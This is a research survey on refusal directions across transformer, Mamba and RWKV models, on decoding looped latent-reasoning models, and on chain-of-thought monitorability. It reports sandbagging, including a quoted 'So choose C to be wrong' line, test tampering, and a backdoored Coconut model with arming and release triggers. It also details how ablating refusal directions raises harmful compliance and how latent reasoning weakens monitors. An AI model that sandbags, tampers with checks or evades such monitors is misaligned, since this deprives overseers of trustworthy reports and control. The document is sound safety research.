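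Yet steering with almost any of these directions had the same effect, pushing refusal rates towards 100% for both harmful and harmless prompts. On the same test set, the unsteered model refused half of each. In Gemma 2, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to refuse all the harmful prompts and 97% of the harmless ones. The exceptions included the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on Qwen.

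The wording of the refusals did differ between directions. The "person" direction produced refusals stressing that the model isn't human, while directions from safety categories produced refusals about harm or illegality.

Different directions can have the same effect on refusal. Suppose refusal depends on the first of three entries in an activation, and the other two affect only the wording. The directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but adding either one raises the first entry by 1. The SAE results are consistent with this, since Joad and colleagues found a small core of features common to all the categories, plus a longer list of features specific to a style or subject.

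The common core does not explain every refusal. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the test requests in the non-safety categories. The 2024 finding therefore still holds fairly well for controlling safety refusals, but it is not a complete account of how models refuse.

### Translating a harm probe from a transformer to Mamba

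All of that work was on transformers. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) asked whether models without attention represent refusal in the same way. They mainly studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure state-space model, and compared it with two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They repeated parts of the study on a second Mamba model (Falcon3-Mamba-7B), the recurrent model RWKV-6, and Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers.

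The first experiment tested whether Falcon-Mamba represents harm at all. A linear probe on the output of its recurrent layers separated harmful from harmless prompts, matched for length and wording, with an AUROC of 0.99. A probe with access only to surface cues scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, so the first probe was responding to the content of the requests.

To find out whether the transformers use the same representation, Bosco and Srinivasan ran two models on the same prompts and looked for the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other:

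R = argmin ‖R Xₛ − Xₜ‖, with RᵀR = I

Here Xₛ and Xₜ contain the source and target models' activations. The condition RᵀR = I restricts R to rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. A more flexible map could stretch the space so that many source directions end up near the target's refusal direction. In tests of such a map, even random directions reached a cosine similarity of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction.

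Suppose activations have only two entries, and the models process four prompts.

| Prompt | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful, chemistry** | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| **Harmful, computing** | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| **Harmless, chemistry** | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| **Harmless, computing** | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

The direction (1, 0) separates harmful from harmless prompts in the transformer, and chemistry from computing in the Mamba model. But a quarter turn, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x), maps each transformer activation exactly onto its Mamba counterpart. It also turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the Mamba model.

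We have to fit the rotation on matching prompts. If we pair each harmful prompt in one model with the harmless prompt on the same subject in the other, the best-fitting rotation sends (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the translated probe misclassifies every prompt.

The real models behaved much like the example. The source model's refusal direction was almost at right angles to the target's before the rotation. After the rotation, a harm probe trained on Llama scored an AUROC of 1.00 on Falcon-Mamba, as high as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. The score fell to 0.33 when Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts. Llama's probe also scored 1.00 on RWKV-6 and Zamba2, compared with 0.43 and 0.52 when the prompts were mismatched.

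The mismatch test is easier to pass than it looks, though. In the example, some rotation would work for any two models that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, whatever else they represented. A stricter control would pair each harmful prompt with a different harmful prompt, which would show whether the models share more than this one distinction.

Tests on unfamiliar kinds of harm give better evidence. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the probes and the rotation on seven categories of prompt and tested them on an eighth, holding out each category in turn. The translated probe's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of Falcon-Mamba's own probe. On discrimination, the hardest category, the translated probe scored 0.75 and the model's own scored 0.78. Some of this agreement may arise because certain prompts are hard for any probe.

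A rotation closely aligns the two activation spaces only after each has been rescaled. Before fitting the rotation, the researchers rescaled every entry of the activations to a common spread, because activation sizes differ between architectures. Without this step, Llama's translated refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 with Falcon-Mamba's own, and Mistral's had 0.35. With it, the similarity was almost 1.

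### Does the translated direction control refusal?

As a causal test, Bosco and Srinivasan removed the translated refusal direction from the target model and measured how often it then complied with harmful requests. As a comparison, they repeated the test with a random direction. Another language model judged the replies.

| Target | Source | No change | Translated direction removed | Random direction removed |
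|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Falcon-Mamba** | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| **Falcon-Mamba** | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| **RWKV-6** | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| **Zamba2, Mamba layers** | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| **Zamba2, attention layers** | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

On Falcon-Mamba, removing the translated direction had about the same effect as removing the model's own direction (41.5%), and removing a random direction had no effect. This is strong evidence that Falcon-Mamba uses a counterpart of the transformers' direction when it refuses.

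The result for RWKV-6 is weaker because a random direction also had a large effect, so part of the change seems to come from disturbing the model in any direction. The judge's scores may overstate the random direction's effect, though. Human raters found that RWKV-6 complied in 1 of 17 replies after the random change and in 17 of 28 after removal of the translated direction, but these samples are small.

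In Zamba2, the effect was large in the Mamba layers and inconclusive in the attention layers, where the confidence intervals overlapped. This may be because only 13 of the model's 81 layers have attention, so most of the harm-related signal may build up elsewhere. Bosco and Srinivasan did not test this explanation directly. If it is correct, tools that examine only attention layers could miss much of what controls refusal in other hybrids, such as Kimi K3.

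The causal evidence for a rotation also covers transfer only one way. When a rotation was used to carry Falcon-Mamba's direction into Mistral, only 3% of the replies were coherent, so the researchers did not count the result. With the more flexible map, transferred directions had the expected effect both ways in all three pairings of a transformer with a Mamba model.

Falcon-Mamba also has a readable signal that does not control behaviour. A probe on the step size, which sets how much each token writes into the state, scored 0.95 on the matched prompts. But replacing the step size with a constant hardly changed the refusal rate, which went from 91.7% to 95.8% in a test of 24 replies. A safety team that detected harm from the step size and tried to control refusal by changing it would probably fail.

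### Where researchers have to look for the direction

The best place to estimate the refusal direction differs between architectures. Bosco and Srinivasan found that a direction estimated from a layer's output before it joins the residual stream could make a model refuse, while one estimated from the stream itself usually made it produce broken text.

One experiment separated where the direction was estimated from where it was added. Under a common jailbreak, Falcon-Mamba complied with 98% of harmful requests. With a direction estimated from the fresh output, the rate was 6%, whether the direction was added to that output or to the stream. With a direction estimated from the stream, the rate was 100%, although this mostly reflects repetitive text that the judge counted as compliance. On Mistral, the three rates were 15%, 23% and 48%.

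A possible explanation is that the stream contains the output of earlier layers as well as the current one. Suppose the harmful and harmless prompts in a sample differ by (4, 0) in the stream because of their subject matter, and the current layer adds a difference of (0, 1) related to refusal. An estimate from the current layer's output alone gives (0, 1), while one from the stream gives (4, 1), which mostly reflects subject matter. The researchers base their rule on observation and do not derive it from theory.

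The rule has exceptions. Directions estimated from the stream reduced compliance on Falcon-Mamba and Llama while keeping responses coherent, but only over a narrow range of low strengths. Joad and colleagues estimated all their directions in the stream and still raised refusal rates in three transformers. So the fresh output seems to be the more reliable place to estimate a direction for strengthening, but the stream can also work.

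Computing a refusal direction as a difference of averages "carries over after refitting" on this report's scale for methods. The calculation stays the same, but researchers have to find the right component in each architecture. In a transformer, the attention and feed-forward outputs both worked. RWKV-6 has two suitable outputs per layer, and Falcon-Mamba has one.

### A direction that transfers is not a better defence

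Bosco and Srinivasan also built a defence they call a gate. A probe checks each prompt, and if it detects harm, the gate strengthens the refusal direction while the model replies. With the gate, compliance under the jailbreak fell from 98% to 5% on Falcon-Mamba, from 98% to 14% on Mistral and from 47.5% to 27.5% on RWKV-6. On Zamba2, it fell from 31.7% to 0% with the gate in the attention layers and to 5% with the gate in the Mamba layers.

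But they acknowledge that the gate defends no better than a much simpler rule, which returns a fixed refusal whenever the same probe detects harm. The two stopped attacks on Falcon-Mamba equally well. On a set of harmless requests that are easily mistaken for harmful ones, the gate refused 46.3% and the simple rule 47.5%, compared with 32.5% for the undefended model.

The gate works less well on longer replies. The main tests stopped after 64 tokens. With 256 tokens, Falcon-Mamba complied with 17.5% of the attacks, only about a tenth of its replies were coherent, and no tested setting was effective while keeping the replies coherent. A fixed refusal avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to write anything.

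The probe is therefore the useful part of the defence, but it worked better on some models than others. On RWKV-6, one published role-play jailbreak completely hid harmful requests from the probe. In Zamba2's Mamba layers, the probe flagged every harmless prompt written in a jailbreak format, even after retraining on such examples. Yet these same layers gave the clearest causal result for refusal, so success in one test does not guarantee success in the other.

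A translated direction is most useful when labelled examples are scarce. The researchers compared a direction translated from Llama to Falcon-Mamba with one computed directly in Falcon-Mamba, using the same 64 labelled prompts for each. On kinds of harm missing from those prompts, the translated direction detected 74.2% of harmful requests and the new one 62.8%, both with a 5% false-alarm rate. On kinds of harm that the prompts covered, the translated direction had no advantage. This is a rare case where something computed for one architecture is worth keeping for another, although reusing it still requires fitting a map to the new model.

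### How much comes from shared training data?

These models differ in architecture but probably learned from much of the same web text, so their similar concepts of harm could come from the data. This would still be good news for safety tools if future architectures also learn from human writing. It would not help much with a system like AlphaZero, which learned from its own games. Researchers would have to train the same architecture on different data to find out how much the data matters.

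Post-training matters too. Codestral-Mamba, a code model based on Mamba-2, rarely refuses harmful requests. A probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but strengthening the refusal direction never made the model refuse. It seems to have learned to recognize harmful requests but not to refuse them. Earlier work cited by Joad and colleagues found that base models sometimes refuse, so post-training may strengthen an existing tendency, and different methods may do so in different ways.

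Even if one direction can be translated, the relationships between concepts may differ. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the refusal direction with the direction that a role-play jailbreak adds to a model's activations. The cosine similarity between the two was negative in Falcon-Mamba (−0.30) and RWKV-6 (−0.49), but positive in the residual streams of Llama (0.65) and Mistral (0.74). Architecture may not explain this difference, since the similarity was close to zero at the transformers' attention outputs. Still, a defence that used both directions cut compliance with the role-play attack from 81.5% to 17.5% on Falcon-Mamba but failed on RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

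The models are also small. Those in the refusal studies have about 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the Mamba model in the SAE comparison has 130 million. If the convergence hypothesis is right, larger models should be more alike, so these results could understate how well concepts transfer between larger models. But Joad and colleagues caution that models with 70 billion parameters or more may have richer or more redundant mechanisms. None of these studies included a hybrid anywhere near the size of Kimi K3.

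Harm may also be an unusually easy concept to transfer, because it is common in training data and developers train models to respond to it. Many of the probes scored close to 1.00, which leaves little room to detect differences between architectures. Testing for deception, or for a model's recognition that it is being evaluated, would be harder and more useful. All the models write from left to right, and their refusals are concentrated in the first tokens of a reply, so the results may not apply to text-diffusion models.

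## What can be read inside models that reason in loops instead of words?

Models built for latent reasoning, unlike those in the last two sections, can carry out long calculations without writing anything. A safety team has to read activations to follow their intermediate steps, so it depends more on interpretability tools than it would with a model that writes its reasoning down.

### Where the intermediate steps are

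Ouro sends its activations through its whole stack of layers four times. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained it to predict the next token at the end of every loop, not just the last. After each loop, an exit gate also estimates whether the model should stop. If the gate gives a 0.2 chance of stopping after each of the first three loops, the probabilities of stopping after loops one to four are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512, because the last loop takes whatever remains. Training minimises

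L = Σₜ pₜ ℓₜ − β H(p)

where pₜ is the probability of stopping after loop t and ℓₜ is the next-token penalty at that loop. H(p) is larger when the stopping probabilities are more spread out, so the second term keeps the gate from always choosing the last loop.

Huginn repeats only its four-layer core. In the design that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe, the opening layers turn the prompt x into an encoding e, and the core then updates a state s that starts as random noise:

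e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

The closing layers turn the final state into a prediction. The number of repetitions varied randomly during training, averaging 32, and only the final prediction counted towards the penalty.

The core receives e again at every repetition, whereas Ouro receives the prompt once and then works only from its own state. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) call the first design a re-read loop and the second a carry loop in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. Suppose a re-read loop follows the rule s ← 0.5s + e, with e = 2. The state approaches 4 whether it starts at 0 or at 100. A carry loop can't recover from a damaged starting state in this way, because that state holds its only copy of the prompt.

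Olszowiec and colleagues saw this difference when they added random noise to the starting states of eight looped models. Noise 50 times the size of the state hardly affected the re-read models, while noise four times its size made every carry model produce broken or unrelated text. Noise twice the state's size cut the smaller Ouro model's refusals of safety-related requests from 73% to 25%. Only 12 of the 73 answers that changed from refusals followed the harmful request, and many of the others answered a misread version of it. A fall in refusals after a strong edit to Ouro's state may therefore mean only that the edit stopped the model from processing the question correctly.

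*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that loops along the text rather than through the layers. The model's last activation is fed back in as the next input, a "continuous thought", instead of being turned into a token. The researchers first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced more of the written steps with continuous thoughts at each stage. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, a small GPT-2 model trained with Coconut answered 34.1% correctly, compared with 16.5% for one trained to answer directly and 42.9% for one that wrote out its reasoning. Without the gradual replacement, Coconut's score fell to 14.4%, so it seems to need written reasoning to learn from.

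### Early attempts to decode looped models

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for step-by-step reasoning in Huginn. They asked it to answer questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 immediately, and read its states with the ordinary logit lens and with the coda lens, which passed each state through Huginn's closing layers before converting it into words.

The two lenses often gave different results for the same state. In one example, the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships" after the fourth layer of the core, while the coda lens returned only digits. After the first layer, the logit lens returned mostly digits, while the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification".

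Lu and colleagues then used the more readable layer for each lens on 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result should have become prominent before the final answer, such as 6 before 7 in 2 × 3 + 1. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few repetitions, with no clear delay between them. Without written reasoning, Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 3.1% at four repetitions to 4.9% at 32, compared with 24.9% when it could write out its steps.

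This is limited evidence against latent reasoning in Huginn, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Huginn answered only 19% of the arithmetic questions correctly, so there may not have been much reasoning to find. And if one lens returns nonsense where another returns digits, a lens may miss reasoning steps that are there.

Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro, were more optimistic. They asked the model whether pairs of questions had the same meaning and recorded its answer after each loop. The answers after loops two and four agreed on only 361 of 1,000 pairs. The researchers took this as a sign of faithful reasoning, since the model had not fixed its answer in advance. But agreement well below half on a yes-or-no question could also mean that the early readout is biased towards one answer. The test shows that later loops change the output, but it does not show what reasoning produced the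 change.

### Unrolling the loop

The Jacobian lens needs a source layer and a target layer, but each of Ouro's layers runs four times. Wang and Reid solved this by treating each run as a separate virtual layer:

virtual layer = 48 × completed loops + physical layer

Layer 10 in the third loop therefore becomes virtual layer 48 × 2 + 10 = 106. An adapter lets the original fitting code treat the model as an ordinary 192-layer network, so the mathematics of the lens does not change.

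On Ouro, a single lens aimed at the final layer, as on a standard transformer, returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. Fitting a separate lens for each loop, aimed at the end of that loop, revealed meaningful concepts that the first lens had missed. For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the loop-one lens returned "boots" and "footwear". The lenses for loop two onwards returned "Italy", which was not in the prompt.

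To find out why the single lens failed, Wang and Reid traced the concept "Italy" from one part of the network to another. They first confirmed that both parts represented the concept, then checked whether the lens's linear map converted the first representation into the second.

| Route | Virtual layers crossed | Similarity of the whole state | Does "Italy" arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.6-27B, middle to end** | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
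| **Ouro, within a loop** | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| **Ouro, loop two to loop three** | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

Wang and Reid attribute the failure to Ouro's training, which requires the end of each loop to predict a token. The loop therefore converts its content into a form close to words, and the next loop converts it back in a nonlinear way that an average linear map does not capture. Distance alone can't explain the failure, since "Italy" survived 39 layers in Qwen, the model without loops, even though the mapped state there resembled the real one less closely.

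They describe the content as destroyed at the boundary and then recomputed. Their edits only partly support this. Removing the direction for one important concept in loop two changed none of 42 correct answers, so later loops can restore a missing concept. But when they removed the ten directions that best reconstructed each state in loop two, only six answers remained correct. Loop three must therefore rely on something from loop two, even if the lens can't track it into loop three.

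The separate lenses also suggest that harder questions take more loops. For a question about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the top reading by the end of loop one, while the answer to 47 + 38 settled only in loop four. But Olszowiec and colleagues found no such pattern on mathematics problems of five difficulty levels, and most answer tokens in Ouro were decided in the first loop. The two findings may be compatible, because most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict however hard the problem is. A monitor that averages over all tokens could miss the few that need more loops.

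### Huginn's moving window

In Huginn, each lens works only for the last one or two repetitions before its target. On a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lens aimed at repetition 4 ranked "Tokyo" first at repetitions 2 and 3. The lens aimed at repetition 8 did so at repetition 7, and the lens aimed at repetition 16 did so at repetitions 14 and 15. The concept was present almost from the start, but no single lens could show this.

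Huginn keeps recalculating a concept such as "Tokyo" from the prompt rather than storing it in its state. Wang and Reid showed this by cutting off the prompt encoding e halfway through the sixteen repetitions. Before the cut, the expected answer had a median rank of 11 in the vocabulary. It fell to 2,749 within one repetition and then to about 40,000, no better than chance. When they instead replaced e with the encoding of a slightly different prompt, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests. A monitor that watched only the state would therefore miss the source of its content.

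Lenses fitted separately for repetitions 8 and 12 were almost identical when compared at the same distance from their targets, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. Researchers can therefore reuse a lens from one repetition on others, though only within the same model.

### Replacing a concept and planting a new one

Wang and Reid could change a concept Huginn was about to name, but could not get it to report an unrelated concept they had planted. In one test, they replaced a concept that the model had already computed and was about to name. The replacement appeared among Huginn's top five answers in 124 of 126 trials (98%), compared with 80% for Ouro and 69% for Qwen. In another, they planted a concept unrelated to what the model was doing and asked what it was thinking of. None of the 97 planted concepts reached Huginn's top 100 answers. Ouro named the planted concept first in 31% of trials,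 and Qwen never came close.

Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to being trained to predict a token after every loop. That training may help, but it probably isn't necessary, because Claude models could also name planted concepts in experiments by Gurnee and colleagues. Ouro and Huginn also differ in size, training data and how they receive the prompt, so comparing the two can't isolate the cause. The contrast shows a risk in relying on models' self-reports for safety work, because Huginn did not report a planted concept even though the edit had changed its activations.

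Edits also have to account for the looping. When Wang and Reid swapped a concept in the middle of Ouro's reasoning, the answer changed as intended in 38% of trials if they edited loops two, three and four, but in only 21% if they edited loop two alone. The later loops partly restored the original answer. Doubling the edit's strength did not make up for editing fewer loops, and it reduced the success rate with all three loops from 38% to 7%. In Huginn, editing the last window had exactly the same effect as editing the last three, with a 13% success rate for both.

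Further training changed the results much less than the difference in design did, and the method and most of the findings held up. Wang and Reid repeated the study on a version of Ouro fine-tuned on about 8.3 million reasoning examples. With newly fitted lenses, the model still named planted concepts 31% of the time, and edits still had to cover every remaining loop. The old lenses have not been tested on the fine-tuned model.

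### Wrong readings that raise no error

The single lens failed on Ouro without appearing to. The software ran normally, and a researcher could easily have concluded from the punctuation in its output that the first three loops did nothing of interest.

Other failures come from the measuring code. A standard activation recorder attached to a looped layer silently overwrites its values on each repetition, keeping only the last. One common way of setting Huginn's number of repetitions turns off derivative tracking during the loop, so the lens consists entirely of zeros. Huginn also starts from a new random state each time it runs, so researchers who don't fix the random seed average over different computations.

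The most misleading error produced a convincing graph in which Huginn appeared to accumulate ideas with depth. Wang and Reid had counted the concepts in each layer using lenses for only four of the model's sixteen repetitions, and the count rose in later layers. But the later layers they measured were closer to their lens's target, which made them easier to read. When they added lenses for the other twelve repetitions, the count was roughly flat through the middle of the network.

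Some of these errors are easy to catch if someone checks for them. Wang and Reid checked that derivatives were nonzero at every repetition, that repeated runs gave identical results, and that the last virtual layer reproduced the model's output. They also edited the model along the lens's directions to see whether its behaviour changed as predicted.

Even when the code is correct, the lens can't distinguish a concept that is absent from one that is present but unused, because it measures how a state influences the output. For example, it might not show a plan that the model is holding for later use.

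Some tools need less adjustment. Olszowiec and colleagues found that attention heads in the last looped layer of each model kept much the same role from one loop to the next. Researchers may therefore be able to reuse the usual descriptions of attention heads instead of writing new ones for each loop.

### Reading continuous thoughts

Continuous thoughts have been easier to decode than Huginn's states, at least in simple arithmetic. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a small model trained with CODI, a method similar to Coconut. On three-step problems, the model stored the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six latent vectors.

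In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested four Coconut and CODI models more systematically. In one problem, the models had to work out how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top readings at successive points included 30, 40 and then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer. When the models answered correctly, the researchers found a complete known solution in 65–93% of cases, compared with 2–8% when they looked for solutions taken from other problems.

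Those figures count numbers in the question as part of the solution. When those numbers were excluded, the rate for three of the four models fell to 8–17%, because these models mostly stored results rather than the numbers used to calculate them. A known solution also appeared in 24–36% of wrong answers, so finding one does not prove that the model used it.

A stronger test is to change the question and see whether the reading changes to match. If there are two crosswords instead of three, the reading of 30 should become 20. For Coconut on GPT-2, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. With a larger base model, the rate fell by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut but hardly changed for CODI.

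Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that Coconut and CODI nearly always gave the same answers to logic puzzles with or without continuous thoughts. This weakens a well-known interpretation of Coconut by Hao and colleagues, who had read several possible next steps from a single continuous thought on such puzzles and concluded that the model searched many paths at once. The thoughts may well contain a pattern that looks like search, but the models didn't need it to answer.

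Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which may be why their latent reasoning is readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, with less guidance from language. Huginn learned this way, and its reasoning has so far been harder to decode.

### Can a probe detect hidden misaligned reasoning?

A safety monitor may not need to decode every step if it can detect that something is wrong. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested this on a Coconut-style model based on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Its dataset, MoralChain, has 12,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral five-step line of reasoning.

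Ramjee trained the model to respond to two artificial trigger tokens. The arming trigger alone led to immoral reasoning but a moral answer. The release trigger alone did nothing, but both triggers together led to an immoral answer. The training replaced the written reasoning with continuous thoughts, as in Coconut.

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Answer in training | Moral answers in the test |
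|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| **Arming only** | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| **Release only** | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| **Both** | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

A model with only the arming trigger is hard to monitor because its answers look normal. Ramjee trained linear probes to distinguish "both" from "release only", where the answers differ, and then tested them on "arming only" against "none", where the answers are nearly the same. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe was right 89.4% of the time at the first continuous thought, but its accuracy fell at every later position, to 71.2% at the fourth and 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee interprets this as planning followed by suppression, and recommends that monitors concentrate on the earliest thoughts.

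The experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation. In both the training pair and the test pair, only one side contains the arming trigger, so the probe may have learned to detect traces of that token. Those traces could also fade as the model moves further from the prompt. A better control would include a token that appears equally often but has no link to immoral reasoning, or test misaligned reasoning that arises without a trigger.

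Even taken at face value, 89.4% is too low for the probe to be the only monitor. If it wrongly flagged 10.6% of normal conversations and one conversation in 1,000 was misaligned, it would raise about 106 false alarms for each misaligned one.

Ramjee did not test Ouro or Huginn, and the best place to look may differ in those models. In Huginn, for example, the first state is random noise, and the prompt enters again at every repetition. The looped models studied by Wang and Reid and by Olszowiec and colleagues are also far smaller than leading systems, with at most 3.5 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth, in this way, so its developer would have to fit and validate the lenses and probes itself.

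## Does monitoring written reasoning survive new architectures and more reinforcement learning?

A model that reasons in loops can reach an answer without producing readable written reasoning, which is a problem for developers who rely on reading it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training holds up in new situations, but he writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method is diminishing.

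*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a monitor might find a model's reasoning in its text. Some tasks are too hard for the model to complete without writing down its working. On other tasks, the model could manage without writing but tends to write anyway. Monitoring is more secure on the first kind of task, because a change in training could remove the tendency to write without removing the need.

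### How much reasoning fits between two tokens?

In a standard transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. To use a result from layer 40 at layer 1, the model has to write a token, which then enters the network as new input. Any chain of steps that doesn't pass through written text can therefore be no longer than the number of layers.

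With L layers, R loops through them and n passes through the network, each producing one token, the longest possible chain is

steps = L × R × n

Suppose each application of a layer is one step of reasoning. A model that applies 60 layers once per token performs 60 steps per token. A calculation with 1,200 sequential steps therefore takes 20 passes, and the model has to write at least 19 intermediate tokens before the answer. If the model runs the same 60 layers four times per token, it performs 240 steps per token and needs only five passes, with four intermediate tokens.

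| Steps in sequence | Fewest intermediate tokens, 60 layers applied once | Fewest intermediate tokens, 60 layers looped four times |
|---|---|---|
| **50** | 0 | 0 |
| **200** | 3 | 0 |
| **1,200** | 19 | 4 |
| **12,000** | 199 | 49 |

Looping raises the limit but doesn't remove it. The 200-step calculation no longer has to appear in the text at all, but the 12,000-step one still requires some written text, about a quarter as much as before. Real models write far more than these minimums, so their text could shrink a great deal before reaching them.

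A trail close to the minimum would also be very hard to read. One token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, so four tokens carry at most 68, which is hardly enough to explain 1,200 steps. The limit guarantees only that some necessary information passes through the text, and a model could in principle use words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues argue that current models don't do this by default, because pretraining on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do.

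The paper also acknowledges two gaps in the argument. Even on a hard task, the harmless part of the reasoning might appear in the text while the incriminating part stays in the activations. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

### Which architectures break the argument?

The argument probably still holds for the state-space and hybrid models in use today. A recurrent layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token, so information still can't return to an earlier layer without becoming text. The state adds a path from token to token, but in Mamba each update is linear in the old state. A long run of updates therefore reduces to one weighted sum, as in the implicit attention maps that Ali and colleagues derived, and adds little sequential reasoning. This doesn't apply to an LSTM, whose gates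 depend on what the network computed at the previous token. This reasoning follows from the definitions, and an experiment could still show that hybrids write less than transformers for some other reason.

How much looped transformers weaken the argument depends on the number of loops. In Huginn, the operator chooses that number, and raising it from 16 to 64 would increase the depth from 68 layers to 260.

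Coconut removes the limit because its continuous thoughts return information to the bottom of the network without turning it into words. In the example above, 19 continuous thoughts could replace the 19 intermediate tokens. Korbak and colleagues named Coconut and Huginn as examples of research that could make developers lose the safety benefit of written reasoning.

### Measuring what a monitor can catch

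The serial-depth argument covers when a model has to write something, but only tests can establish whether what it writes is useful to a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents a suite of such tests built at OpenAI, which the company announced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is cheating, so the written reasoning doesn't have to be a complete account of what the model computed.

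The suite has three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In one, the model answers cybersecurity questions after learning that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge. If its answers get worse, the monitor should be able to find the reason. One transcript included the line "So choose C to be wrong."
- **Process tests** use problems with few possible solutions. If every correct solution to a mathematics problem needs one of a few known theorems, the monitor looks for one of them in the reasoning.
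- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks whose results have an unambiguous label. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes all the checks, the model must have tampered with them.

In most of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking served as the monitor. Guan and colleagues score it with a metric called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears cases that don't. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

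They chose g-mean² because models misbehave at different rates, and common alternatives vary with that rate as well as with the quality of the monitoring. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheating cases and 99% of honest ones. With 100 of each, its F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, is 0.99. With 100 cheating cases and 10,000 honest ones, F1 falls to about 0.66, while g-mean² stays at 0.98. But the unchanged g-mean² doesn't show that about half the monitor's warnings are now wrong, with 100 false alarms and 99 correct ones.

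Most of the models Guan and colleagues tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. A monitor given only the reasoning did much better than one given only the actions and final answer. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, as we'd expect if models that reason at greater length do more of the work in text.

Model size matters for a similar reason. A smaller model that writes more can match the performance of a large model that writes little, and the smaller model is easier to monitor. It also uses more computation overall, which Guan and colleagues call a "monitorability tax". A developer willing to use the extra computation can therefore improve monitoring without retraining anything.

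The tests have two limitations. An intervention test can't show whether a particular wrong answer was deliberate or a mistake, so the score depends on differences across many samples. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* and added a filter that makes these estimates more robust to noise. The tests also need the model to misbehave often enough to measure, which becomes less likely as alignment improves.

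### Reinforcement learning can help, depending on the reward

Korbak and colleagues worried that large amounts of reinforcement learning would make written reasoning less legible. In RLHF, people supply or judge nearly all the data, which rewards text that people can follow. A program that checks only the final answer does not reward legibility, so a model could drift towards any notation that helps it get the answer right.

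Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of OpenAI's leading models at the time. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that it can even improve it. They trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on tasks with checkable answers, and rewarded only accuracy and format. They periodically planted hints in test questions and measured whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer.

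The table gives the average change in g-mean² for both models. The early number compares the best score in the first 300 training steps with the score before training. The late number compares the rest of training with that early best.

| Training data | Early change (steps 0–300) | Late change (steps 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| **All four kinds** | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| **Instruction-following only** | +0.17 | +0.03 |
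| **Code only** | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| **Mathematics only** | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| **Science only** | +0.06 | 0.00 |
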